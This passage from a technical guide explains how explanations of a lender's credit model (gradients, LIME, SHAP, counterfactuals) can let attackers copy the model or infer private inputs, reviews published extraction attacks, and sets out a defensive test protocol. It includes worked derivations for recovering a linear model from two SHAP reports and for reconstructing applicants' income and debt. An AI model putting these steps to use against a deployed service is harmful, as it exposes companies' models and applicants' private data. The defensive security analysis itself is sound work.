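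Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker Clarify. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes a live endpoint that returns predictions with feature attributions. According to *Clarify availability change*, AWS closed the product to new customers from 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. Amazon recommends the SHAP library, which Clarify uses to compute attributions.

These services send explanations to the company that uses them. The lender's software would then control which explanations and settings reach the applicant. Google lets the caller change the baseline with each request. If the lender gave applicants that choice, an attacker could pick a baseline that differed from the submitted record only in income and learn exactly how much that difference changed the score.

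On Amazon's service, the caller can include a parameter that overrides the endpoint's setting for explanations (AWS, *Invoke the endpoint*). The parameter can be a condition that the service checks for each record (AWS, *The EnableExplanations expression*). The lender could use it to explain only scores below 0.5, so that approved applicants would receive no explanation. A company that switches to running SHAP or LIME itself will have to build such restrictions into its software.

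### Added leakage

The lender needs to know how much an explanation adds to what an attacker could do anyway. Oksuz and colleagues define this added leakage as

$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q),$$

where $M$ is a measure of success, $A$ the attack, $o$ the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ the query budget. Only the explanation differs between the two terms. If $M$ measures error, so that lower is better for the attacker, the subtraction runs the other way.

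Suppose that after 1,000 queries, an older attack that uses only decisions copies the lender's model with 80% fidelity, and a new attack that also uses LIME coefficients reaches 92%. The new attack also chooses its queries better and still reaches 89% without the coefficients, so the coefficients account for only three of the 12 points gained.

Many published results don't isolate the effect of explanations, because researchers who propose a new attack often change the query strategy, the optimizer or the copy's architecture at the same time as they add explanations. In a study of membership inference, Han Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their attack without explanations. It still did much better than older attacks, so explanations accounted for only part of the improvement. Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training copies with and without explanations in a single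 design. Explanations raised the copy's accuracy by between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points, depending on the image dataset.

A weak baseline can exaggerate how much extra information explanations leak, even when everything else is the same. An attack built around explanations may work badly without them, although a different attack would have done well. The lender should therefore also run the best attack it can find that uses only decisions, and should include attacks that derive their own explanations from those decisions in its search. If the best of these does as well as the attack that is given explanations, withholding explanations will achieve little.

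Testing SHAP requires one more comparison, because a full SHAP explanation reveals the score, which the form doesn't otherwise show. The lender should test three versions of the form: decisions only, decisions with scores, and decisions with SHAP values. If the attack works as well with scores as with SHAP values, the score is probably the problem, and the lender could instead release an explanation that doesn't add up to the score, such as the names of the top features.

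### Counting queries

A fair comparison also needs a consistent way to count queries. With LIME's documented defaults, one explanation request makes the model score 5,000 variants of a tabular record or 1,000 of an image. For the lender, 100 requests would run its model 500,000 times. A study that compares 100 explained queries with 1,000 plain ones may therefore be comparing 500,000 model evaluations with 1,000.

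The attacker sees only a summary of those scores, which by default has at most ten coefficients. But to compute the same explanation independently, they would have to submit all 5,000 variants. Among other methods, a Shapley approximation that uses 25 orderings of 14 features takes about 350 evaluations, while a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The number of requests determines how much an attacker pays and how likely the lender is to notice, while the number of evaluations shows how much of the model's behavior went into each reply. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that studies report both where possible, along with how many values each reply contains, how precise they are and how many alternative explanations it offers.

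### Choosing the measures

The main measure of extraction is fidelity, which is how often the copy agrees with the original model. The copy's accuracy is a poor substitute, because two models that each classify 85% of applicants correctly can still disagree on as many as 30% of them. A claim to have recovered the whole model also requires a test on points spread across the input space, since realistic applicants may never reach some branches of a decision tree.

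The lender should plot fidelity against the number of queries, once with explanations and once without. The vertical gap between the curves is the fidelity gained for a given number of queries, and the horizontal gap is the number of queries saved at a given fidelity. Both matter because explanations often reduce the queries needed to copy a model without making the final copy much better. If both attacks reach 95% fidelity, but the one with explanations needs 500 queries and the one without needs 5,000, comparing them only at 5,000 queries would show no added leakage.

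For membership inference, the lender should measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the customers in the training data with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is 50.25%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing alone.

The false-positive rate has to be low because most of the people an attacker checks may not be members. Suppose a list of 10,000 people includes 100 members, whose records were used to train the lender's model. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% correctly flags five members and wrongly flags 99 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about ten.

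Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. At 0.1%, a test with 1,000 non-members allows a single false accusation, so the result could depend on one unusual record. Even with 10,000, it allows only ten. Results can also vary widely between records, and outliers tend to be easier to identify. Some attacks target only records that look vulnerable. Oksuz and colleagues want studies of such attacks to report what share of records they cover and how the attacker would choose them.

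### The lender's threat description

The table below fills in the description for the lender's web form. Oksuz and colleagues don't cover evasion, but the same headings work for it. The query budgets are assumptions, and a real lender would base them on its own traffic and limits.

| | Copying the model | Finding out whose records trained it | Getting a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A rival lender | Someone who already holds a customer's record | An applicant who expects a refusal |
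| Record in each query | Invented | The customer's, or a close variant | The applicant's own, with false entries |
| Knowledge of the model | The 14 features on the form | The 14 features on the form | The 14 features on the form |
| Output without an explanation | Approval or refusal | Approval or refusal | Approval or refusal |
| Source of the explanation | Returned by the form | Returned by the form | Returned by the form |
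| Other data | The rival's own loan records | Similar records, for training shadow models | None |
| Query budget | 10,000, each chosen after seeing earlier replies | 10 per customer | 20, each chosen after seeing earlier replies |
| Measure | Fidelity after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | True-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% | Share of attackers who turn a refusal into an approval |

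In each column, the lender runs the attack first with decisions alone and then with each explanation it is considering, keeping the other entries fixed. If it plans to email full SHAP reports, it also needs a column for leaked reports. In that column, the attacker is a thief, the data belongs to the applicant who received the report, and the measure is how accurately the thief can reconstruct her income, debts and other inputs.

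## Testing whether gradients, LIME or SHAP let someone copy the model

The first attacker in the lender's threat description is a rival who wants to copy its model. For some models, the lender can judge this threat without an experiment, because simple algebra shows that the rival can recover the whole model from a few explanations.

### Models that a few explanations give away exactly

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a single gradient of a linear model is enough to learn all its weights, because the gradient is the list of those weights.

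A logistic regression is almost as exposed, even if the lender hides its scores. One gradient still reveals the weights up to a common factor, which gives the direction of the decision boundary but not its position. To find the position, a rival can take two applications that differ only in income, one approved and one refused, and keep testing the midpoint. If the incomes start €200,000 apart, 18 tests locate the boundary to within a euro. About 20 queries therefore produce a copy that agrees with the lender on practically every application.

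With SHAP, two explanations are enough for a linear model. Suppose the method treats the features as independent and fills in absent ones from the reference records. An absent feature then contributes, on average, its weight $w_i$ times its mean $\mu_i$. Once the feature is known, it contributes $w_ix_i$ instead. The difference doesn't depend on which other features are already known, so it is the same in every ordering, and the SHAP value is simply

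$$\phi_i(x)=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

The attacker knows $x_i$ and receives $\phi_i$, which leaves two unknowns per feature. A second application $x'$ with a different value for that feature supplies the second equation:

$$w_i=\frac{\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')}{x_i-x'_i},\qquad \mu_i=x_i-\frac{\phi_i(x)}{w_i}.$$

In the following made-up example, the lender uses only income and debt, in thousands of euros, and reports a base value of 0.50.

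| Application | Income | Debt | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| B | 55 | 12 | +0.15 | −0.04 |

The weight on income is $0.25/25=0.010$, and the weight on debt is $0.16/(-8)=-0.020$. The means are 40 for income and 10 for debt. The base value is the model's output at the means, so the constant is $0.50-0.40+0.20=0.30$. The attacker now has the full model, $0.30+0.010\times\text{income}-0.020\times\text{debt}$, and also knows the average income and debt in the lender's reference records. With 14 features, two applications are still enough if they differ in all 14.

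The same derivation works for a logistic regression if the lender explains the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a score of $p$, which are linear in the features. If the lender explains the score itself, the values do not have this simple form, but they still add up to the score, and 15 scores are normally enough to solve for the weights.

It also extends to the points-based scorecards common in lending, which give each feature points according to its level and use the total to determine the decision. A feature's SHAP value is its points minus the average points for that feature. Each application can test a new level of every feature at once, so if no feature has more than ten levels, ten applications and their SHAP values are enough to reproduce the scorecard.

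Someone who has the weights and means can also use the formula to calculate the applicant's income and debt from a leaked SHAP report. A 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues describes how Toma and Kikuchi recovered inputs exactly in this way from the Shapley values of a linear regression.

LIME reveals a linear model's weights less directly. Each LIME coefficient equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the applicant's bin and its average in the other bins, plus sampling noise. An attacker who can estimate the bins can therefore estimate the weights.

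### Gradients of neural networks

A neural network is harder to copy because its slopes change from one input to another. Milli and colleagues analyzed a small one with $d$ inputs and a single layer of $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $A_i\cdot x$, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is active on one side of a flat surface through the input space and inactive on the other. Together, these surfaces divide the space into cells. Within a cell the same units stay active, so the network is linear and its gradient is constant. Crossing one surface switches one unit on or off, which changes the gradient by that unit's contribution, $w_iA_i$.

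Take the network $f(x)=2\max(x_1,0)+3\max(x_2,0)$ and move in a straight line from $(-1,2)$ to $(2,-1)$. The gradient starts at $(0,3)$, becomes $(2,3)$ when $x_1$ turns positive, and becomes $(2,0)$ when $x_2$ turns negative. The changes are $(2,0)$ and $(0,-3)$, which are the two units' contributions apart from their signs. The algorithm does the same for a network it can't see:

1. It draws a random line through the input space and searches by bisection for the points where the gradient changes. At each one, it subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other.
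2. It queries the network's output at $2h$ points and solves a set of linear equations to find out on which side each unit is active.

With high probability, this recovers an exactly equivalent network with on the order of $h\log h$ queries. An attacker who sees only numeric outputs needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries. The network has $dh+h$ parameters, and each output gives one number, while each gradient gives $d$. Gradients therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly $d$, which is 14 for the lender but 784 for a model that takes 28-by-28-pixel images as input.

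The proof assumes exact gradients, a single hidden layer and no more hidden units than inputs. Withholding gradients doesn't make such a network safe. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries* that an attacker can recover one from its outputs alone, up to a small error, in polynomial time.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies instead of solving for the weights. They compared copies that learned only from the target model's predictions with copies that also learned to match its gradients. The training loss for the second group was

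$$\ell(x)=\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\ell_M(x),$$

where $\hat f$ is the copy, $\ell_M$ measures the mismatch in predictions and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Target model | Goal | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
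|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | The target's accuracy | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper networks, CIFAR-10 | 75% accuracy | About a tenth as many | Ten times as many |

This comparison nearly isolates the added leakage, because the two kinds of copy differ only in whether they use gradients. But Milli and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy, not their fidelity. They also chose all the inputs at random, so a prediction-only attack with better-chosen queries might have narrowed the gap.

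The benefit also depended on what the attacker knew. Gradients helped very little when the attacker tried to copy a VGG11 network with a ResNet-18. They helped more when the attacker had no real images and sent random noise. Ten such queries with gradients produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced one with 71%.

### Copying without any data

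Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, looked more closely at attackers who have no data of their own. Their attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, to produce images on which the copy and the target model disagree. The copy then learns from the target's answers to those images. To train the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement $L$ changes with each pixel:

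$$\nabla_xL=\nabla_xf\cdot\frac{\partial l}{\partial f}+\nabla_x\hat f\cdot\frac{\partial l}{\partial\hat f}.$$

Here $l$ is the loss that compares the two models' outputs. The attacker can calculate everything on the right except $\nabla_xf$, the target's gradient. Earlier attacks instead queried slightly altered images and estimated $\nabla_xL$ from the differences. A gradient explanation gives the attacker $\nabla_xf$ exactly.

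On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 72.1% accuracy after a million queries with gradients and 33.6% without them. After 20 million queries, it reached 92.3% with gradients and 80.6% without them, compared with 95.5% for the target model. Oksuz and colleagues cite slightly different figures for MEGEX in their review. There, the copy reaches about 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries with gradients and after 20 million without them.

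That eightfold saving may overstate how much the explanations help. The baseline attack, DFME, had reached 88.1% in its developers' own tests, well above what Miura and colleagues got when they ran it. Compared with the developers' figure, gradients added about four percentage points after 20 million queries, rather than twelve. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they added nothing, since both attacks reached 92.5% after two million queries. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run in which the copy was still below 40% accuracy after ten million queries, and a real attacker would have had to make those queries too.

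The explanations in this study were unusually detailed. Each reply contained a slope for every combination of pixel value and class, or 30,720 numbers per image. A service that explained only the predicted class would return a tenth of that. Even with this much detail, MEGEX matters mainly to companies that sell predictions in bulk, because a lender would almost certainly notice 2.5 million loan applications from one person.

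The evidence on smoothed gradients is mixed. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad, even with settings chosen to give the clearest maps. Oksuz and colleagues' review reports that, with MEGEX, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were useful on SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but less effective than raw gradients on CIFAR-10. In a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai attacked Integrated Gradients and concluded that harder datasets call for more exact gradients. The results may differ because MEGEX moves in the direction of the gradient, and an average over a neighborhood, or over a path from a baseline, can point in a different direction. A lender that smooths its gradients to make them easier to read shouldn't assume that this also protects the model.

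### Using LIME and SHAP to choose the next query

LIME and SHAP explanations are cruder than gradients, and they are also available for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, used them in a different way. Their attack doesn't try to recover the model from the explanation's numbers. It uses the explanation to decide what to ask next:

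1. Start with a few realistic records for each class and put them in a queue.
2. Submit the next record and read the decision and explanation.
3. Add the record and decision to the copy's training data, unless that class already has its quota.
4. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest, usually three, and make new records by changing them.
5. Put the new records in the queue, leaving out duplicates, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.
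6. Train the copy on everything collected.

Step 4 depends on the method. LIME reports the bin that each feature falls in, so the attacker moves the feature to a value right next to the edge of its bin. SHAP gives no such value, so the attacker adds or subtracts a fixed step, such as the feature's standard deviation.

Oksuz and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that recommends one of 17 crops from seven measurements of soil and weather. The tree recommends oranges for one record with humidity of 91.71 and potassium of 9. LIME ranks humidity, potassium and phosphorus as the most influential features. The attacker changes humidity to 88.49, right by the edge that LIME reported, and leaves the other six values unchanged. For the same record, SHAP attributes influence only to potassium and humidity. The attacker changes both by 10, raising potassium to 19 because lowering it would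 give an impossible value of −1.

The results look impressive compared with those of earlier attacks. The table covers logistic regressions and decision trees trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Target model | AUTOLYCUS | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, logistic regression | 100% fidelity after 100 queries | Exact after 644 |
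| Iris, decision tree | 100% fidelity after 10 queries | Exact after 246 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 99.8% fidelity after 1,000 queries | Exact after 1,485 |
| Adult, decision tree | 93.7% fidelity after 1,000 queries | Exact after 18,323 |

The last row doesn't show that explanations cut the number of queries needed to copy a tree by a factor of 18. The earlier attack on trees, path-finding, continues until it has found every branch, while AUTOLYCUS stops with a copy that disagrees with the target on about one record in 16. Path-finding also relies on different information (an identifier for the branch each record ends up in) and on being able to submit incomplete records. Oksuz and colleagues took path-finding's query counts from other researchers' publications rather than running it on their own target models. The Iris results are also fragile, because the dataset has only 150 flowers.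 With 15% of them set aside for testing, a fidelity of 100% means agreement on about 23.

A fair test would compare AUTOLYCUS with the same loop without the explanations, and the original study didn't include one.

### Running the same attack without the explanation

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two useful parts of the explanation, the feature ranking and LIME's bin edges. They switched each part on and off while holding the rest of the attack fixed, across all 30 combinations of six datasets and five model types.

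The ranking did not help on average. Choosing features by their SHAP values gave a fidelity 0.16 percentage points lower than choosing them at random, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. In individual cases, the effect ranged from −11.2 to +9.8 points. The biggest gains were for trees and forests trained on a mushroom dataset, but there was no general rule for predicting when the ranking would help. LIME's rankings did no better.

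The bin edges helped, by 6.66 points on average and by 40.9 points for a logistic regression on the crop data. But by default LIME puts them at the quartiles of a reference dataset, so they describe the data, not the model. A quartile of humidity would be the same whatever the model recommended, although the AUTOLYCUS study calls the edges decision boundaries. An attacker with similar records can calculate quartiles too. Magara and colleagues tried this in the 12 cases where the edges had clearly helped, and the attacker's own edges worked better than the service's by 0.71 points. On the crop data, one record per class was enough to produce the attacker's edges.

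They then compared complete attacks, each with the same query budget and starting records.

| Version of the attack | Choice of features | Bin edges | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Random | None | 68.8% |
| Ranking only | LIME's ranking | None | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | LIME's ranking | From LIME | 76.3% |
| Own edges | Random | From the attacker's records | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | Random | From the attacker's records | 80.1% |

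CUTPURSE, the last attack in the table, adds two search techniques to the version above it: generating more varied records and bisecting between records that receive different decisions. It does not use explanations.

LIME adds no fidelity compared with the fourth row, though a lender that compared AUTOLYCUS only with the first row would conclude that it adds 7.5 points. If the lender then removed the bin edges from its explanations, it would stop AUTOLYCUS as published but not an attacker who computes quartiles to use as edges. On the crop data, removing the edges cut the fidelity of the copied logistic regression from 80.4% to 39.5%, and using the attacker's own edges raised it to 82.3%.

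*LoMime* (2026), a later attack by the AUTOLYCUS researchers, supports the same conclusion. It reuses AUTOLYCUS's method of altering records to copy models from their decisions alone.

These results have limits that matter for the lender. Magara and colleagues let the attacker see a probability for every class, while the lender's form returns only a decision. Their attacker also knew the type of model and had records from the right population. When they gave the attacker records from only about a third of the classes, the service's bin edges were 5.4 points better than the attacker's. A rival lender probably has suitable records, but a newcomer may not. For Adult, the dataset most like loan applications, bin edges made little difference, between −1.8 and +2.6 points.

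The more serious limit is that neither AUTOLYCUS nor CUTPURSE uses the sizes of the SHAP values. Magara and colleagues found no reliable benefit from SHAP rankings when copying logistic regressions, even with up to 1,000 queries. Yet an attacker who uses the sizes can work out the model algebraically from two full SHAP explanations if the service explains log-odds, or about 15 if it explains the score. A lender that tested only with AUTOLYCUS could conclude that SHAP was harmless for a logistic regression and then release explanations that reveal the whole model.

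Attacks on image classifiers can also fail to use all the information an explanation contains. AUTOLYCUS failed on these classifiers because all the pixels had about the same importance, so ranking them gave the attacker no useful guidance and changing one pixel revealed nothing. This is a weakness of the attack and doesn't show that image explanations are safe. Milli and colleagues used the gradients for all the pixels together to copy models, which would have taken ten to a thousand times as many queries without gradient maps.

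### Training the copy to match the explanations

Milli and colleagues' training loss is one example of a more general technique, in which the attacker trains the copy to match the target model's explanations as well as its predictions. Each reply then gives the attacker many more numbers to train on.

Anli Yan and colleagues have developed several attacks of this kind for image classifiers. One, DTMEA, trains a single network to learn predictions and explanations together as two tasks. According to Oksuz and colleagues' review, it gained more on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 than on the simpler MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Another, described in *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, combines the idea with a generator, as in MEGEX, so the attacker needs no images. The scoping review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also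 reports that matching makes the copies more accurate.

Yan and colleagues measured accuracy gains of 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points. These are useful to an attacker, but far smaller than one would expect from the hundredfold reduction in queries that Milli and colleagues reported. The two results don't conflict, because accuracy and query count are different measures.

*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) applies matching to graph neural networks, which take networks of connected items as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. For a molecule, an explanation marks the atoms that mattered most. The attack, EGSteal, trains the copy to match the target's explanations of which parts of the graph matter, and also uses those explanations to create additional training graphs. Oksuz and colleagues report that on NCI109, a dataset of chemical compounds, EGSteal raised fidelity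 by 11.59 percentage points over an attack that used only predictions, although the gain varied with the type of network and explanation.

That figure combines the effect of matching with the effect of the additional graphs. To separate them, CUTPURSE suggests creating the same number of additional graphs by altering random parts of each molecule. If the copy then did just as well, the benefit would come from having more training graphs, not from what the explanations reveal about the model.

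Matching is also easier with some explanations than others, because the attacker has to adjust the copy's parameters to bring its explanations closer to the target's. This is straightforward for a neural network with gradient explanations, but awkward for a decision tree explained by LIME, which computes each coefficient from the model's outputs on thousands of random variants of the input. With SHAP, a simpler option for any kind of model is to add up the values and train the copy on the resulting scores.

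### A test protocol for the lender

Before running an attack, the lender should check whether its model is linear, logistic or a scorecard. If it is, the lender already knows that releasing gradients or full SHAP values would let someone copy it. The lender should still solve the equations once, using explanations with the rounding and settings that applicants would receive, and measure the copy's fidelity.

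For any other model, such as a large ensemble of trees, the lender can run four versions of the attack.

| Version | What the attacker uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Decisions, with features chosen at random | How well does the attack work by itself? |
| On | Decisions and the lender's explanations | How much better does it work with explanations? |
| Substitute | Decisions, and rankings or bin edges made from the attacker's own records | Would withholding the explanations help? |
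| Best alternative | Decisions and the strongest attack that needs no explanations | Could the attacker do as well in some other way? |

The first three versions must use the same starting records, query limit, type of copy and random seeds, so that only the explanation differs. CUTPURSE is a reasonable candidate for the fourth. It normally discards some of its generated records when the target's confidence is 80% or lower. The form doesn't show confidence, so the lender would have to drop that step.

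The lender should run the "on" version once for each way of using an explanation. One run should use explanations to choose queries, as AUTOLYCUS does. If the explanations are gradients, another run should train the copy to match them. If they are full SHAP values, another should train the copy on the scores they add up to. Counterfactuals need different attacks because they give the attacker points next to the decision boundary.

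A single run isn't enough, because a lucky set of starting records can make any version look good. Magara and colleagues trained ten target models on different splits of the data, ran every version against each one, and averaged over the copies. They criticize the original AUTOLYCUS evaluation for reporting the best of several copies, chosen using the same test records that measured its fidelity. An attacker without those records couldn't make that choice.

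The test set has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. One test set in the CUTPURSE study had 85 records, so a single disagreement changed fidelity by 1.18 points. With 2,000 records and a fidelity of about 90%, the margin of error is roughly 1.3 points either way.

The lender also needs to know what fidelity a useless copy would reach. If the lender's model approves 80% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone has 80% fidelity. Some published results look weaker when compared with this kind of baseline. In the CUTPURSE study, AUTOLYCUS reached 71.0% fidelity when copying a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicted the lower income would probably have done at least as well. Reporting fidelity separately for approved and refused applicants makes such failures easy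 to spot.

The lender's fidelity curves should cover all four versions, with points at, for example, 100, 250, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the Amplification of Security and Privacy Risks*, also measure the risk from explanations by how much more efficient they make an attack, including how many queries they save. The ranking of the versions can change with the number of queries. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS, because it can use up to 55 of them on its additional searches. In the examples that Magara and colleagues plotted, it had caught up by 250. A lender that limits each applicant to a few dozen queries should therefore give most weight to the results at the lowest query counts.

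If the "on" version still outperforms the other three, the lender can remove parts of the explanation one at a time and repeat the test each time. It might first round the numbers, then release only the order of the features, and then only the names of the top four. The step that closes the gap indicates which part was helping the attacker.

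## Testing whether counterfactuals let someone copy the model

A refusal shows only that an application is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A counterfactual adds a point just across the boundary. If that point is the closest approved application to the original, the attacker also knows that any nearer application would be refused.

In the earlier income example, finding a boundary point by bisection took 18 decisions. A counterfactual provides one in a single request, and sometimes provides much more information about the model.

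### One counterfactual of a linear model

The two-feature lender from earlier scores applicants as $0.30+0.010\times\text{income}-0.020\times\text{debt}$, with income and debt in thousands of euros. It approves scores of 0.50 or above, so its decision boundary is the line $\text{income}-2\times\text{debt}=20$. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 0.20. The closest point on the boundary has an income of 36 and debts of 8.

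The attacker sees only these two points, and subtracting one from the other gives $(6,-12)$. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the boundary is perpendicular to $(6,-12)$, and so to $(1,-2)$. The counterfactual lies on the boundary and $36-2\times8=20$, so the boundary is the line where the first coordinate minus twice the second equals 20. The attacker has recovered this line from one reply and can predict every decision, but not the scores.

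The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The boundary is straight, as it is for a linear or logistic model.
- The generator, meaning the software that searches for counterfactuals, returns the exact closest point.
- It measures straight-line distance, in units the attacker knows.
- Every feature can change and can take any value.

A small overshoot does little harm to the attack. If the search stops at a score of 0.51, the counterfactual is $(36.2,\,7.6)$. The direction is still right, and the copy wrongly refuses only applicants who score between 0.50 and 0.51.

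The choice of distance matters more. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model for any mathematically smooth distance, such as straight-line distance. One is not enough if the generator minimizes the sum of the absolute changes. Debt counts twice as much per euro as income in this model, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is always to debt, and the same applicant gets the counterfactual $(30,5)$. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and that debt matters at least as much as income, but not how much more. A second application, with an income of 50 and debts of 30, returns $(50,15)$, and the line through the two points is the boundary.

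With $p$ features, Otto and colleagues need at most $p+1$ counterfactuals except in unlucky cases, which means 15 for the lender. This applies to the distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred because it changes few features. An easily readable explanation therefore raises the number of queries an attacker needs from one to 15, while bisecting with decisions alone would take roughly 250 (14 boundary points at 18 decisions each).

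A lender might instead suggest a point safely inside the approved region, so that a small setback doesn't undo the applicant's efforts. An attacker who knows the size of the margin needs the same number of counterfactuals, plus the decision on each original application. Otto and colleagues count those decisions as added protection, but the lender's form already returns the decision along with the counterfactual.

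### Training a copy on the replies

Most models aren't linear, and the usual attack on them is to train a copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, submitted records to neural networks and trained copies on the records and their counterfactuals, each labeled with the target model's decision. Every record comes with a counterfactual from the other class, so the copy's training data is balanced. On the Adult census data, the copies' fidelity depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the target's training data.

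| Attacker's knowledge of the training data | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from the same population | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed, but not how they go together | 86% | About 93% |
| None | 82% | 84–86% |

A rival lender with its own loan records is in the first row. Knowing the target network's architecture made no real difference.

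For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals, and its fidelity was only 81%. This baseline is suspiciously weak, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the counterfactuals added. The copy predicted the true incomes with 76.1% accuracy, about what a model gets on Adult by predicting the lower income for everyone. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the baseline's fidelity went from 71% to 85% when the copy's architecture changed.

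Some services return several counterfactuals so that people can choose between routes to approval, but this also gives an attacker several labeled points per query. Aïvodji and colleagues used DiCE, a tool that searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the original input but different from one another. They varied the number returned per query from three to seven, and fidelity rose with the number.

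### Why the copy's boundary ends up in the wrong place

An attacker who treats counterfactuals as ordinary training records misses some of the information they reveal. Training tends to put the copy's boundary about midway between examples of different classes, but the target model's boundary is right beside the counterfactual. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call this mismatch the decision boundary shift.

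In the two-feature example, the refused application is $(30,20)$ and the counterfactual is $(36,8)$. Their midpoint is $(33,14)$, which has a true score of 0.35. A copy with its boundary there approves everyone who scores between 0.35 and 0.50, whom the lender refuses. This error is worst when there are few queries, and when the lender explains only refusals, because every error then moves the boundary in the same direction.

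Wang and colleagues fix this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and requesting a counterfactual for it. If the generator overshoots by 0.01 in both directions, the first counterfactual is $(36.2,\,7.6)$, with a score of 0.51, and the second is $(35.8,\,8.4)$, with a score of 0.49. Their midpoint is $(36,8)$, exactly on the boundary. They train the copy on these pairs instead of on the original applications.

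Across two artificial and three real datasets, DualCF had the highest fidelity when queries were scarce. The gaps between all the attacks, including those that used only decisions, shrank as queries increased, so counterfactuals mostly reduced the number of queries needed. However, DualCF needs two requests for each starting record, and the second is for an explanation of an approval, so a lender that explains only refusals blocks this attack.

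It doesn't block the one that Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) describe in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*. They changed the training loss instead:

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{CE}(\hat f(x),\,y) & \text{for an ordinary record with decision } y,\\ \mathrm{CE}(\hat f(x),\,k)-h(k) & \text{for a counterfactual with }\hat f(x)\le k,\\ 0 & \text{for a counterfactual with }\hat f(x)>k.\end{cases}$$

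Here $\hat f$ is the copy, CE is cross-entropy (the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions), $k$ is usually 0.5, and $h(k)$ is a constant that makes the loss zero at $k$. If the copy gives a counterfactual a score of 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.51, so training pushes the score toward 1 and the boundary away from the counterfactual. The new loss is zero, so training does not change the score.

With 400 queries, counterfactuals for refusals only and a copy of the same architecture, fidelity on test records was as follows.

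| Dataset | Ordinary loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% |
| Taiwanese credit card clients | 89% | 99% |
| HELOC, applicants for home equity credit | 91% | 96% |

Dissanayake and Dutta balanced the two classes in Adult, so a copy that gave everyone the same answer would be right only about half the time. That makes their 94% more impressive than a similar figure on the original data would be. But both columns use counterfactuals, so the table measures the benefit of the new loss, not how much the counterfactuals add to the leakage.

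### How many counterfactuals a curved boundary takes

The right-angle argument also works for curved boundaries. The line from an application to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so each reply gives the attacker a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. If the approved region is convex, with no dents, these surfaces enclose it in a many-sided shape called a polytope. More counterfactuals add more sides, so the polytope fits the region more closely.

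For $n$ randomly chosen queries and $d$ features, Dissanayake and Dutta proved that the expected share of inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks at the rate

$$\epsilon=O\bigl(n^{-2/(d-1)}\bigr).$$

With two features, doubling the number of queries cuts the error to a quarter. With 14 features, the error scales as the number of queries to the power $-2/13$, so halving the error takes about 90 times as many queries.

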